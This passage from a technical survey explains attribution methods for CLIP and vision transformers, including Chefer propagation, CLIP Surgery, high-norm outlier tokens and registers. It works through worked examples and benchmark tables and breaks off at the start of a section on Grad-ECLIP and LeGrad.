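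$$R_j=\sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\,R_i$$

Here $x_j$ is an input, $w_{ji}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $i$, and $R_i$ is that unit's relevance. If a unit with relevance 0.8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

This scheme has several problems in transformers. Their activation functions can output negative numbers, so Chefer and colleagues pass relevance only through inputs whose product with the weight is zero or positive. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can make the relevance shares very large. If the two parts are 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 divides into shares of 1,000 and −999. These shares still add up to 1 but are useless. Attention multiplies two computed matrices, the attention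 weights and the values, and propagating relevance through this product can change even the total.

They fixed the last two problems by rescaling the two parts so that each gets a share of the relevance proportional to the absolute value of its total. The totals of 1,000 and −999 then become about 0.5 each.

The method multiplies the relevance of each attention weight, $R^A$, by that weight's gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. It then adds the identity matrix and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout. The gradient matters because LRP maps hardly change with the target class in practice. Chefer and colleagues found this for both plain LRP and a partial version of it.

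### The second method: gradient times attention

The 2021 paper that introduced Chefer propagation removes LRP and uses the attention weight itself in place of its relevance. The procedure is short:

1. Run the model once and store the attention matrix $A$ of every head in every layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the target output with respect to every attention weight.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads.
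4. Start with $R=I$, go through the layers from the input towards the output, and update $R$ at each one.

$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A\,R$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over heads, $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and the plus sign keeps only positive values. After two layers, $R$ equals $(I+\bar A^{(2)})(I+\bar A^{(1)})$, which is rollout with $\bar A$ in place of the plain attention matrix.

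In the one-head example from the previous section, GradCAM gave the dog patch and the lawn patch 0.2 each. The new rule first multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient, then sets negative products to zero. The dog patch therefore gets 0.8, and the lawn patch, whose product is −0.4, gets zero.

There is a reasonable justification for multiplying attention by its gradient, although it came later. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, point out that neither the Chefer paper nor several methods that copied the step had explained it, and they offer a derivation. As the previous section noted, the gradient for an attention weight $a_i$ is the dot product of the patch's value vector $v_i$ with the direction $g$ that raises the score. Multiplying it by the attention weight gives

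$$a_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i}=g\cdot(a_i v_i)$$

The vector $a_i v_i$ is exactly what patch $i$ adds to the class token, and its dot product with $g$ estimates how much that addition changes the score. The calculation therefore depends on the value vectors, even though they don't appear explicitly in the rule. The estimate is linear, so it holds for small changes but may be poor for large ones.

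Chefer and colleagues gave practical reasons for dropping LRP. Their new rule needs only a few hooks that read out the attention matrices and gradients, while LRP needs a custom version of every layer. LRP also brought little benefit. When they put it back into the new method and tested it on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, two of the four results got slightly worse, one changed by less than a tenth of a point and one stayed the same. The simpler rule also extends to models in which one kind of input attends to another.

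Such models need additional matrices. When text tokens attend to image tokens, the method keeps one matrix for relevance within the text ($R^{tt}$), one for relevance within the image ($R^{ii}$) and one that links the two ($R^{ti}$). The linking matrix starts at zero, because the text holds no image content before the first such layer. Each cross-attention layer then updates it:

$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+(\bar R^{tt})^{\top}\,\bar A\,\bar R^{ii}$$

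The bars on the two $R$ matrices mark a normalisation that gives equal weight to a token's own content and the content it has absorbed. Further rules apply when later layers mix the linked tokens again.

### Tests on models other than CLIP

Chefer and colleagues tested the second method on four models. Two of them, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answer questions about images. VisualBERT puts image and text tokens into one sequence and uses ordinary self-attention, while LXMERT also has cross-attention. For each of these two models, they computed maps for 10,000 random samples from the validation set of VQA, a collection of questions about photographs. They then removed either image or text tokens step by step and recorded how often the model still answered correctly.

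The perturbation tests remove tokens in two orders. Positive perturbation removes the most relevant tokens first, as in a deletion test, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. Negative perturbation removes the least relevant tokens first, so a larger area is better, because the model should stay accurate while it loses only unimportant tokens.

The third test used ViT-Base, an image classifier, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. It removed between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels instead of removing tokens. The table gives the areas for LXMERT and ViT, in percent.

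| Method | LXMERT, image regions: negative / positive | LXMERT, words: negative / positive | ViT, pixels: negative / positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer propagation | 63.24 / 51.10 | 48.70 / 21.61 | 54.61 / 17.32 |
| First method, with LRP | 61.46 / 52.75 | 48.24 / 21.68 | 54.16 / 17.03 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 61.34 / 54.17 | 38.32 / 32.56 | 45.55 / 23.99 |
| GradCAM on attention heads | 60.08 / 59.21 | 37.99 / 34.14 | 41.52 / 34.06 |
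| Rollout | 58.64 / 57.23 | 32.05 / 39.29 | 53.10 / 20.05 |

Chefer propagation clearly outperforms this version of GradCAM in every test. It performs about as well as the first, LRP-based method on words and on ViT, which supports the decision to drop LRP. The two methods also perform about equally well on VisualBERT, except in one text test, where Chefer propagation has a sizeable lead.

The other comparisons need some care. The image scores for LXMERT lie close together partly because the model can often answer from the question alone, so its accuracy never falls to zero even with the whole image removed. LXMERT also receives an image as 36 regions that an object detector selects in advance, and ranking these is much easier than ranking the patches of a raw photograph.

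On ViT, rollout comes within 1.5 points of Chefer propagation in the negative test, although it ignores the target. ImageNet pictures usually have one main subject, so a map that finds the subject does well whatever class it is supposed to explain. Chefer and colleagues have better evidence that their maps respond to the target. When they mapped the correct class instead of the predicted class, the negative score rose from 54.61 to 55.67 and the positive score, where lower is better, fell from 17.32 to 16.72. The gains are small, but the two classes are often the same, which limits how large they could be.

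The accuracy curves also have the mismatch described in the first section, because each map explains the output for one class, while accuracy also depends on the outputs for the other classes.

The fourth model was DETR, which draws boxes around objects. Chefer and colleagues tested localisation by turning the relevancy map of each detected object into a mask and comparing it with hand-drawn outlines on 5,000 COCO images. Their method's average precision was 13.1, against 7.2 for the first method, 5.6 for raw attention, 2.3 for GradCAM and 0.1 for rollout. To get usable scores, they lowered the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects. They report that with a stricter threshold, the baselines were only slightly better than chance and their own method was two to three times better.

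None of the four models is CLIP. The paper opens with CLIP as an example of why such explanations matter, and the authors released a CLIP notebook. But the instructions for reproducing results cover only VisualBERT, LXMERT and DETR, according to the repository's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

The largest gains over the first method also came from DETR, with a smaller gain on LXMERT's image regions, but both tests depend on the cross-attention rules, and CLIP has no cross-attention. The results for ViT, VisualBERT and the words in LXMERT are the most relevant to CLIP because they depend mainly on the rule it uses. They give good reason to prefer Chefer propagation to GradCAM on attention heads, but they are weaker evidence that Chefer maps are faithful in absolute terms. The models in these tests were also trained to pick an answer, not to match a caption. Later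 sections describe tests on CLIP itself.

### One run for each encoder

In CLIP, no image token attends to a text token. The relevance matrices that link the two would stay at zero, so the rules reduce to $R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$, applied once to the image encoder and once to the text encoder. As in GradCAM, the text affects the image map only through the gradients.

After the last update, each row of $R$ gives the relevance of every token to one particular token. The image map is the class token's row, without the entry for the class token, and the word weights are the end token's row.

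In VisualBERT, one calculation produces a single row containing the relevance of every word and image region. CLIP's two rows are calculated separately in different networks, so a patch's score of 0.4 can't be meaningfully compared with a word's score of 0.4, and the scores don't show which word relates to which patch.

In CLIP's text encoder, no token can attend to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout on such a network favours the first words, because every later token can attend to them, and suggest correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to. Chefer propagation multiplies layers in the same way but has no such correction, so the same bias is likely if it runs over many layers of CLIP's text encoder.

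### What the CLIP code differentiates

The formula does not specify which output to differentiate. Towhee (2022), a software library whose version of the method builds on the original implementation, uses the cosine similarity multiplied by CLIP's learned scale factor. Its code differentiates the entry for the chosen image and text in CLIP's `logits_per_image` table.

A blog walk-through of the method, *Generic Attention-model Explainability* (2022), prints the values for one picture and three texts:

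| Text | Scaled cosine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "a bald man" | 22.72 | 0.33 |
| "a rocket in space" | 16.11 | 0.0004 |
| "a man" | 23.42 | 0.67 |

The scale factor is about 100, so the cosines are roughly 0.23, 0.16 and 0.23. If a user asks for the map of "a bald man", the code differentiates that text's logit, 22.72. It doesn't use the softmax probability, 0.33, or the other two texts, so the map can highlight features that match "a man" just as well.

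Towhee also normalizes the word weights. Its code takes the end token's row, drops the start and end markers, and divides the remaining values by their sum. The word weights therefore always add up to one, whether the words contributed a lot to the score or almost nothing.

The code also needs a starting layer. Towhee's default is layer 11 for both encoders, which is the twelfth and last layer of a Base-size CLIP because the count starts at zero. A demo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, also builds on the authors' repository and has a slider for the vision encoder's starting layer. The slider defaults to the last layer, which is 11 for the Base models and 23 for the 24-layer ViT-L/14.

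With only one layer, there is no propagation between layers, so $R$ becomes $I+\bar A$. The class token's row is then that layer's attention times its gradient, with negatives removed and heads averaged. One such demo on Hugging Face describes its scores as gradient-weighted attention rollout, but its default setting uses one layer and so performs no rollout. The resulting map closely resembles GradCAM on attention heads, except that it multiplies attention by gradient before averaging.

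A fixed default can also affect models of different depths differently. Towhee's function skips the first 11 layers by default, so it propagates relevance through only one layer of a Base model but 13 layers of a 24-layer Large model.

### How the starting layer reorders the patches

The choice can reverse the ranking of the patches. For example, suppose an image encoder has two layers and three tokens: the class token, patch 1 and patch 2. The numbers below are invented entries of $\bar A$, after gradient weighting, clipping and averaging.

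| Row of $\bar A$ | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0 | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| Layer 1, patch 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, patch 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In layer 2, the rows for the patches are zero, because CLIP's score doesn't depend on the final patch tokens.

$R$ starts as the identity. After layer 1, the class token's row is (1, 0.14, 0.035), patch 1's row is (0, 1, 0) and patch 2's row is (0, 0.5, 1), which records that patch 2 now holds some content from patch 1. Layer 2 takes 0.1 of patch 1's row and 0.3 of patch 2's row and adds them to the class token's row:

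$$(1,\;0.14,\;0.035)+0.1\,(0,\;1,\;0)+0.3\,(0,\;0.5,\;1)=(1,\;0.39,\;0.335)$$

Patch 1 has a final relevance of 0.39, against 0.335 for patch 2. Its total is the sum of 0.14 from layer 1, 0.10 from layer 2 and 0.15 through patch 2. If the calculation starts at layer 2 instead, with the same image, caption and score, the row is (1, 0.1, 0.3) and patch 2 is three times as bright as patch 1.

Either map can be defended. If patch 2 mostly passed on what it had received from patch 1, the one-layer map highlights the wrong patch and the full calculation corrects this. But the 0.5 in layer 1 comes from the gradient of the final score, so it already reflects everything that later layers do with patch 2, including how much the class token takes from it. The full calculation counts that step a second time when it multiplies the 0.5 by 0.3. Chefer and colleagues justify the multiplication by pointing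 out that earlier layers have already mixed the tokens, but they don't derive it from the score.

Because of this double counting, multiplying the score by a constant can change which patch ranks higher in the full map, though it shouldn't. Suppose the numbers above belong to the scaled cosine. For the plain cosine, every gradient is 100 times smaller, and so is every entry of $\bar A$. The contributions that involve one layer shrink by a factor of 100, but the contribution through patch 2 is a product of two entries, so it shrinks by a factor of 10,000. The patches now get about 0.0024 and 0.0034, so patch 2 is ahead again. The one-layer map doesn't have this problem, because the constant disappears when the software rescales the map.

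Chefer and colleagues measured how much the extra layers contribute, though only for the first method and on ViT.

| Layers used | mIoU | Negative perturbation | Positive perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.95 | 54.16 | 17.03 |
| Last layer only | 59.93 | 52.43 | 18.01 |
| One layer near the input | 39.06 | 37.42 | 27.33 |

Most of the performance comes from the last layer, and the rest add one or two points, so the one-layer default seems a reasonable shortcut, at least for that classifier. It may work less well for CLIP. In the replacement tests described in the first section, the last four attention layers together made the large direct contribution to the image embedding, and a map of the final layer alone leaves out the other three.

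The second paper also tests the update rule by replacing $R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$ with $R\leftarrow \bar A R$, which discards the previous matrix instead of adding to it. On DETR, average precision fell from 13.1 to 0.1. On LXMERT's words, the positive perturbation score rose from 21.61 to 41.72, which is worse than rollout. The toy example shows why, because without the addition only routes with an attention step in every layer count, so patch 1 gets 0.15 and patch 2 gets 0.

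### What the rule leaves out

Setting negative products to zero has a side effect when different heads' products have opposite signs. Suppose a layer has two heads, and the table shows attention times gradient for each.

| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean with signs kept | Mean after removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lawn | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

On balance the lawn lowers the score slightly, but the rule removes the −0.8 before averaging and so ranks the lawn above the dog. This is a milder form of the fault that Chefer and colleagues found in rollout, where contributions that should cancel add up instead. Averaging first and then removing negatives would give the lawn zero.

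There is an argument for clipping negative entries at some point in a calculation with several layers. Otherwise, two negative entries along the same route would multiply to a positive number, and two harmful steps could make a patch look helpful. But this argument doesn't require clipping inside each head, and it doesn't apply to the one-layer default.

As in GradCAM, the clipping also hides evidence against a match, and flipping the sign of the gradients recovers it in a separate map. With several layers, however, subtracting this map from the original doesn't give the net effect.

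The rule also has no step for the feed-forward layers. These layers can't move content between tokens, but they can strengthen or erase what a token holds. The gradients pass through them and reflect some of these changes, but the rule passes $R$ from one attention layer to the next without accounting for them. Judging by the replacement tests, the loss from this omission may be modest for CLIP, though those tests measured only direct effects.

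The rule also accounts for value vectors only partly. Within a single layer, the gradient includes their effect, as Cui and Fan's derivation shows. Across layers, $R$ keeps only one number for each pair of tokens, which can show that patch 2 received information from patch 1 but not which information. If the class token later takes information from patch 2, the rule passes part of the relevance back to patch 1, even if that step used only information that patch 2 had from the start.

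Finally, the gradient is computed as if each attention weight could change independently, but the softmax forces the weights to sum to one. Suppose two patches have nearly identical value vectors, and each has attention 0.5 and a gradient of +2. Both get a relevance of 1. If one were removed from the attention step, the softmax would give its weight to the other, and the class token would receive almost the same vector. Each patch therefore looks important in the map, even though the score would hardly change without it. Photographs contain many near-duplicate patches, such as grass and sky, so this probably happens fairly often.

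## Why CLIP maps often mark the background instead of the object

The simplest map of a CLIP score colours each image patch by the cosine similarity between its final token and the text embedding, without using gradients or attention weights. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that such maps of thousands of labelled photographs were reversed on average, with the background scoring higher than the object named in the text. GradCAM maps of a vision transformer had the same fault. The reversal appeared in every CLIP model they tried, and Li and colleagues concluded that CLIP tends to favour the background. But their experiments suggest that the reversal arises mostly in a part of the network that has no effect on the score.

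### Measuring a reversed map

For these raw similarity maps, Li and colleagues enlarge the grid of cosines to the size of the image and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. They then compare the map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Their measure, score contrast, is the mean map value on the object minus the mean value off it:

$$\text{contrast}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{p\in G}M_p-\frac{1}{|\bar G|}\sum_{p\in \bar G}M_p$$

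Here $M_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, $G$ is the set of pixels inside the outline, and $\bar G$ is the rest of the image. They average the result over the images in each class, then over classes, and report it as a percentage between −100 and 100.

For example, take an image with four patches and the text "a dog".

| Patch | Map value | Inverted map value |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0 | 1 |
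| Dog's body | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lawn, left | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lawn, right | 1 | 0 |

The map's mean value is 0.2 on the dog and 0.8 on the lawn, so the score contrast is −60. Subtracting every value from 1 changes the contrast to +60.

Mask overlap can't detect this kind of failure. In an earlier paper, *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried thresholds in steps of 0.01 and kept the best one for each image. In the example, the best threshold for the original map marks all four patches. The overlap is then 2 out of 4, or 50 percent, which is just the share of the image the dog fills.

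Something similar probably happened with real photographs. On ImageNet-S50, a set of 752 ImageNet pictures with outlines for 50 classes, the raw similarity maps of five CLIP models had overlaps between 27.87 and 28.18 percent. The models included both ResNets and vision transformers, so such close agreement suggests that an uninformative map scores about 28 percent on this dataset.

The table shows the 2023 results on ImageNet-S50.

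| Map | ViT-B/16, score contrast | ViT-B/16, overlap | ResNet-50, score contrast | ResNet-50, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw similarity | −18.84 | 27.87 | −26.50 | 28.18 |
| GradCAM | −11.05 | 28.59 | +1.30 | 34.39 |
| Chefer propagation | +6.77 | 43.37 | not applicable | not applicable |
| gScoreCAM | +7.47 | 24.75 | +33.80 | 62.21 |
| Inverted similarity | +16.14 | 48.00 | +26.50 | 54.45 |
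| CLIP Surgery | +36.50 | 62.41 | +43.28 | 66.05 |

CLIP Surgery is Li and colleagues' own fix. Of the older methods, gScoreCAM does very well on the ResNet but poorly on the transformer, as expected, since it relies on convolutional channels. Chefer propagation scores the object only slightly higher than the background. Its contrast on ViT-B/16 was between 4 and 8 on all four datasets in the study, while GradCAM's was between −11 and −19.

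The GradCAM result may not apply to every method called GradCAM. Gandelsman and colleagues also compared maps from CLIP transformers with object outlines in ImageNet images, and GradCAM reached an overlap of 44.50 percent, between raw attention at 43.83 and Chefer propagation at 47.47. They followed Chefer's evaluation protocol, in which GradCAM runs on attention heads, so they probably used a different version from Li and colleagues. The two studies also used different CLIP weights and images.

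The inverted map, the most revealing row in the table, comes from the 2022 paper and is 1 minus the raw similarity map. Inversion should therefore change only the sign of the contrast, as it does for the ResNet, but the transformer's contrast is 16.14 instead of 18.84, which suggests that the two figures come from slightly different runs. On ViT-B/16, the inverted map beats both GradCAM and Chefer propagation. Inverting a map adds no information about CLIP, so a method can gain 20 points of overlap without becoming any more faithful. The inverted map also shows that the patch tokens do separate the object from its surroundings, although with the wrong sign.

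### Attention between unlike regions

In 2022, Li and colleagues blamed the way CLIP pools the image into one vector. They froze CLIP and trained new projection layers on three million image–text pairs, varying only the pooling method. The score contrast was −13.86 with attention pooling, −4.11 with average pooling and +16.67 with max pooling, which takes each channel's highest value across the image. They argued that average-like pooling shifts features between the object and the background. Replacing the image encoder with DINO, a model trained without text whose attention follows objects more closely, did not fix the maps.

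A simpler reading of the pooling result is that training acts on individual patches much more directly with max pooling, which takes each channel from one patch. With attention or average pooling, training matches the text only to a mixture of many patches, so no single patch has to resemble the text.

By 2023, researchers had shifted to explaining the problem through CLIP's attention layers. CLIP learns separate projections for queries, keys and values, and its training doesn't require patches of a dog to attend to other patches of the dog. Li and colleagues argue that the attention therefore links unlike regions, so background patches pick up features of the object and object patches pick up features of the background.

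To test this, they took the patch with the highest value on the similarity map, averaged its last-layer attention over the heads, and measured how much of that attention fell on the object. Few images passed their thresholds with CLIP's own attention, but most did with the modified attention described below.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. On a reversed map, the highest-scoring patch is probably in the background. If a lawn patch attends to other lawn, it is attending to similar patches, but the measure counts this as a failure because the attention misses the object. The ablation of the repair is much better evidence because it changes the attention and examines the effect on the map.

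### What an empty caption lights up

Raw similarity maps also contain small bright spots in places unrelated to the text. Li and colleagues found that these spots barely depended on the text. When they gave CLIP an empty string, which leaves only the start and end markers for the text encoder to process, the map had very similar spots to the maps for objects that were in the picture. They also measured the distances between maps on PASCAL Context, a dataset with labels for objects and surroundings, and the results were consistent with the visual comparison.

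They attribute the spots to features that all texts share. This fits what CLIP's training rewards, since adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the loss unchanged. A patch can therefore have a high cosine with every caption, including an empty one. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 makes the problem worse, because the shared part may cover most of the range and leave little room for what is specific to the text. (A later section returns to this with prompts that name absent objects.)

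Their remedy is to subtract the shared part. They multiply the image and text features channel by channel, average the products over all the texts in a list, subtract this average and add up the channels. Since all these steps are linear, the result for patch $i$ and text $t$ reduces to

$$S_{i,t}=\cos(x_i,t)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}w_u\cos(x_i,u)$$

where $x_i$ is the patch's feature vector, $N$ is the number of texts and $w_u$ gives more weight to texts that match the whole image well. The weights hardly differ in practice. With the scale of 2 that Li and colleagues use, a text whose cosine with the image is 0.1 higher gets only 22 percent more weight.

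Here is an invented example for the text "a dog".

| Patch | Cosine with "a dog" | Average cosine with all texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Lawn | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Spot in the sky | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The subtraction moves the brightest patch from the spot in the sky to the dog. When there is only one text, such as a full caption, the method subtracts the cosine with the empty string instead.

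The subtraction makes the map contrastive, like the maps in the first section that compare one class with others. It shows how much better a patch matches "a dog" than it matches the other texts on the list, so the map depends on which texts are listed.

The shared part is also present in the image embedding, which CLIP uses to compute its score. Li and colleagues applied the subtraction there too and used the results to find all the labels that apply to each picture. Mean average precision, a measure of how well the right labels and images rank above the wrong ones, rose from 47.09 to 52.61 percent on PASCAL Context and from 35.58 to 47.19 percent on NUS-WIDE, a large collection of web photographs. For a given image, the subtraction removes the same amount from every text's score, so it can't change which text scores highest. But that amount differs between images, so removing it makes scores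 easier to compare across them. The gains are good evidence that CLIP's scores contain a large component that has little to do with the particular text.

### CLIP Surgery step by step

CLIP Surgery combines this subtraction with two changes to the network, and it involves no training. The original attention compares queries with keys, while the new version compares values with values:

$$\text{softmax}(s\,QK^\top)\,V\quad\longrightarrow\quad\text{softmax}(s\,VV^\top)\,V$$

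$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $s$ is a scale factor. Each patch now attends to patches with similar values. For example, two dog patches might have the value vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.4), and a lawn patch (0, 1). The first dog patch then gets dot products of 1 with itself, 0.9 with the other dog patch and 0 with the lawn, so most of its attention stays on the dog.

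The other change is a second path through the network. Replacing the attention in many layers at once would give each later layer inputs unlike those it saw in training. So the original path runs as before, and from depth 7 onwards a parallel path collects the outputs of the new attention:

1. At the starting depth, take the tokens from the original path and add the output of the value–value attention.
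2. At each deeper layer, compute the value–value attention from the original path's tokens and add the output to the running sum.
3. Skip all the feed-forward layers on this path.
4. After the last layer, compare the summed patch tokens with the texts and subtract the shared part.

Li and colleagues dropped the feed-forward layers because the outputs of these layers matched the correct labels poorly. They projected each layer's contribution to the class token into the shared image-text space and measured its cosine similarity with the correct labels. The similarity for the last feed-forward layer was only 0.1231, well below the average similarity between the full image embedding and wrong labels. They concluded that these layers push features towards wrong labels and so hurt the model.

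That conclusion goes too far, because classification depends on the difference between the cosines for the right and wrong labels. A layer can have a low cosine with both and still help to tell them apart. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of the feed-forward layers in a ViT-B/16, accuracy fell by about three points. They used OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP with different weights, but the feed-forward layers seem likely to help a little in the original CLIP too.

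The ablation used ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context.

| Version | Score contrast |
|---|---|
| Raw similarity map | −16.73 |
| New attention in the last layer only | +29.13 |
| New attention in several layers, no second path | −7.73 |
| New attention in several layers, with the second path | +32.30 |
| Second path with feed-forward layers only | −4.28 |
| Second path with attention layers only | +34.32 |

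The bottom row's score equals the full method's, so the modified versions probably all include the subtraction of shared features. In a separate test, the two network changes alone reached 31.15, and the subtraction raised this to 34.32. The subtraction can't be reversing the sign, because two versions that probably include it still have a negative contrast.

Most of the improvement comes from changing only the last layer, which greatly affects what we can conclude about CLIP from the reversal.

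### Patch tokens with very long vectors

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) offers another explanation for odd bright spots in the background. The paper mainly studies DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and reports that about 2 percent of the model's final patch tokens had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These outliers sat mostly on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

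To find out what the outlier tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers that each took a single token as input. The classifiers predicted a token's position in the image with 41.7 percent accuracy for ordinary tokens and 22.8 percent for outliers. But they identified the type of aircraft in a picture with 79.1 percent accuracy from outliers and only 17.1 percent from ordinary tokens. The researchers propose that the model learns to recognise redundant patches, discards their content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

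If CLIP does the same, a bright square in the sky could reflect information about the dog. The map would be correct about the token but misleading about the pixels underneath it. This differs from marking the wrong token, and no method that only colours each token's original square can fix it.

Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input. The model can use these for storage and discards them at the end. The models they trained with registers had no outlier patches. One was an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which did have outliers when they trained it without registers. Its accuracy on ImageNet, without further training, was 60.1 percent with registers and 59.9 percent without them, so removing the outliers did not reduce its accuracy.

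In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that the outliers in another OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 appear after the feed-forward part of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at the outlier positions. The class token then attends strongly to those patches. To move the outliers out of the image, they appended one blank token, copied each of these neurons' highest activation to it, and set the neurons to zero everywhere else. Accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent. In a test of plain attention maps from OpenCLIP, the overlap with outlined objects rose from 34.7 to 40.0 percent, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0 to 74.2 percent.

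CLIP needs the outliers' large values somewhere, but they don't have to be on a background patch. When Jiang and colleagues switched the neurons off without providing a new token, accuracy dropped by about 20 percent.

They also tested OpenAI's original CLIP on about 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word written on them. CLIP chose the written word over the object in 50.5 percent of cases. After they moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, this fell to 7.5 percent, almost the same as when they painted over the word (7.6 percent). So a patch that becomes an outlier in CLIP seems to lose its own content. It is less certain that outliers in CLIP hold information about the whole image, because the classifiers that found such information ran on DINOv2. That explanation may also be incomplete for DINOv2. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch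 Tokens* (2026) links outliers in DINO models more to texture and structure, and finds high-level concepts mainly in the registers.

Not every bright spot in an attention map comes from a high-norm outlier. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* that OpenCLIP has these outliers, with at least as many in the Base size as in the much larger Huge size. They also found patches in DINOv2 that attracted a lot of attention without having a large norm, which a method that removes large norms would miss.

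Outlier tokens could plausibly cause the spots that Li and colleagues saw with an empty string, since they form before the text is used. They are a poor direct explanation for the reversal because there are too few of them. If 2 percent of the 196 patches in ViT-B/16 are outliers, there are about four. In a background of roughly 140 patches, raising four from 0 to 1 changes the score contrast by about 3 points, compared with the observed −18.84. Outliers could have a larger indirect effect if many other patches attend to them and take on their content.

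In their OpenCLIP model, Darcet and colleagues found that the outliers were clearly visible in the keys and queries but not in the values, even without registers. They relied on visual inspection and left the cause for future work. This observation may connect the two explanations, because value–value attention may clean up the map partly by using values that lack the outliers. One could test this directly by moving the outliers with Jiang and colleagues' method and then measuring the score contrast of the raw similarity map.

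*ClearCLIP* (2024) instead identifies the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, as the main source of noise in patch maps, based on a comparison of vector norms across CLIP models of different sizes. It removes that connection and the feed-forward layer, and lets patches attend to each other by similarity, much as CLIP Surgery does. Several explanations thus lead to similar fixes, so a better-looking map doesn't show which explanation is right.

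### Does CLIP favour the background?

The raw similarity map shows the final patch tokens, which play no part in the score, as the first section explained. Li and colleagues call this map the most direct evidence of how CLIP works because it requires no extra operations. They acknowledge the problem in passing in their 2022 paper, where they write that CLIP "skips the image features" that the map shows.

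In the last layer, attention between patches affects only the patch tokens. In the ablation, changing the attention in this layer was enough to move the contrast from −16.73 to +29.13. If this change were made only for the patch tokens, the map would switch from the background to the object while every CLIP score stayed exactly the same. The network changes in the full repair raised the contrast to +31.15, but mean average precision for recognition stayed at 47.09 because recognition still used the original path.

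Measuring what each patch adds to the image embedding is a better way to test whether CLIP relies on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues did this with the decomposition described in the first section. Their maps fell largely on the object, with an overlap of 54.50 percent and 75.21 percent of pixels correct, better than every other method they compared. The reversal of object and background therefore does not appear in the vectors that enter the score.

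This evidence has limits too. Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted a heat map averaged over all ImageNet classes before comparing the maps with outlines, so the result shows what favours one class over an average class. Some of the raw cosine similarity may well come from the background. The calculation also covers only direct effects.

CLIP does use the background in some cases, as the Waterbirds experiment in the first section showed. (Part of the improvement from removing the background heads may not be specific to them, since removing the best of five random selections of heads also raised the lowest group accuracy, to 57.7 percent.) If CLIP misclassifies a bird because of the water behind it, a faithful map has a negative score contrast, and CLIP Surgery would look better the more it hid CLIP's reliance on the water.

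Another objection to CLIP Surgery is that it changes the computation it is supposed to explain. It adds a second path, which uses value–value attention and skips the feed-forward layers, and CLIP has no such path. Li and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, stressing that CLIP Surgery uses CLIP's own parameters, leaves the original path intact and needs no fine-tuning or additional model. They criticise methods with extra training for no longer explaining the original CLIP. This distinction is fair, because their own 2022 method trained new projections with the help of DINO's attention, so some of its good localisation came from another model, whereas CLIP Surgery can only bring out information that CLIP's weights already extract.

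CLIP Surgery uses CLIP's weights but changes the computation, so it shows that CLIP's parameters can locate a dog without showing that the dog's location determined the score. This doesn't matter for tasks that only need the location. When labelling every pixel in PASCAL Context, the method reached an overlap of 29.3 percent, compared with 22.4 percent for MaskCLIP, another method that uses CLIP without training. Using its maps to explain a score requires other evidence, such as the deletion and insertion tests in a later section.

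Maps made using registers also call for caution. A CLIP trained with registers is a different model, so its maps explain its own scores rather than the original model's. Moving the outliers in an existing CLIP into an added token changes the model less, but the class token may still draw on that token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) raises this possibility for vision transformers with registers in general. If the class token gets much of its information from registers, a map over the patches can look clean but omit a large part of what produced the score.

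## Grad-ECLIP and LeGrad: gradient maps redesigned for CLIP

CLIP Surgery takes its maps from a path that doesn't feed into the similarity score. Zhao and colleagues object that such maps may highlight features that play no part in the score. Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, returns to the score's gradient. They introduced it in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024) and later added a fuller derivation and more ablations. LeGrad, also from 2024, is another gradient method, designed for vision transformers in general and tested mostly on CLIP-type models. Grad-ECLIP replaces the attention weights of Chefer propagation with looser ones, and LeGrad drops them. Their maps look much better but follow CLIP's own calculation less closely.

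### Attention that lands on a few patches

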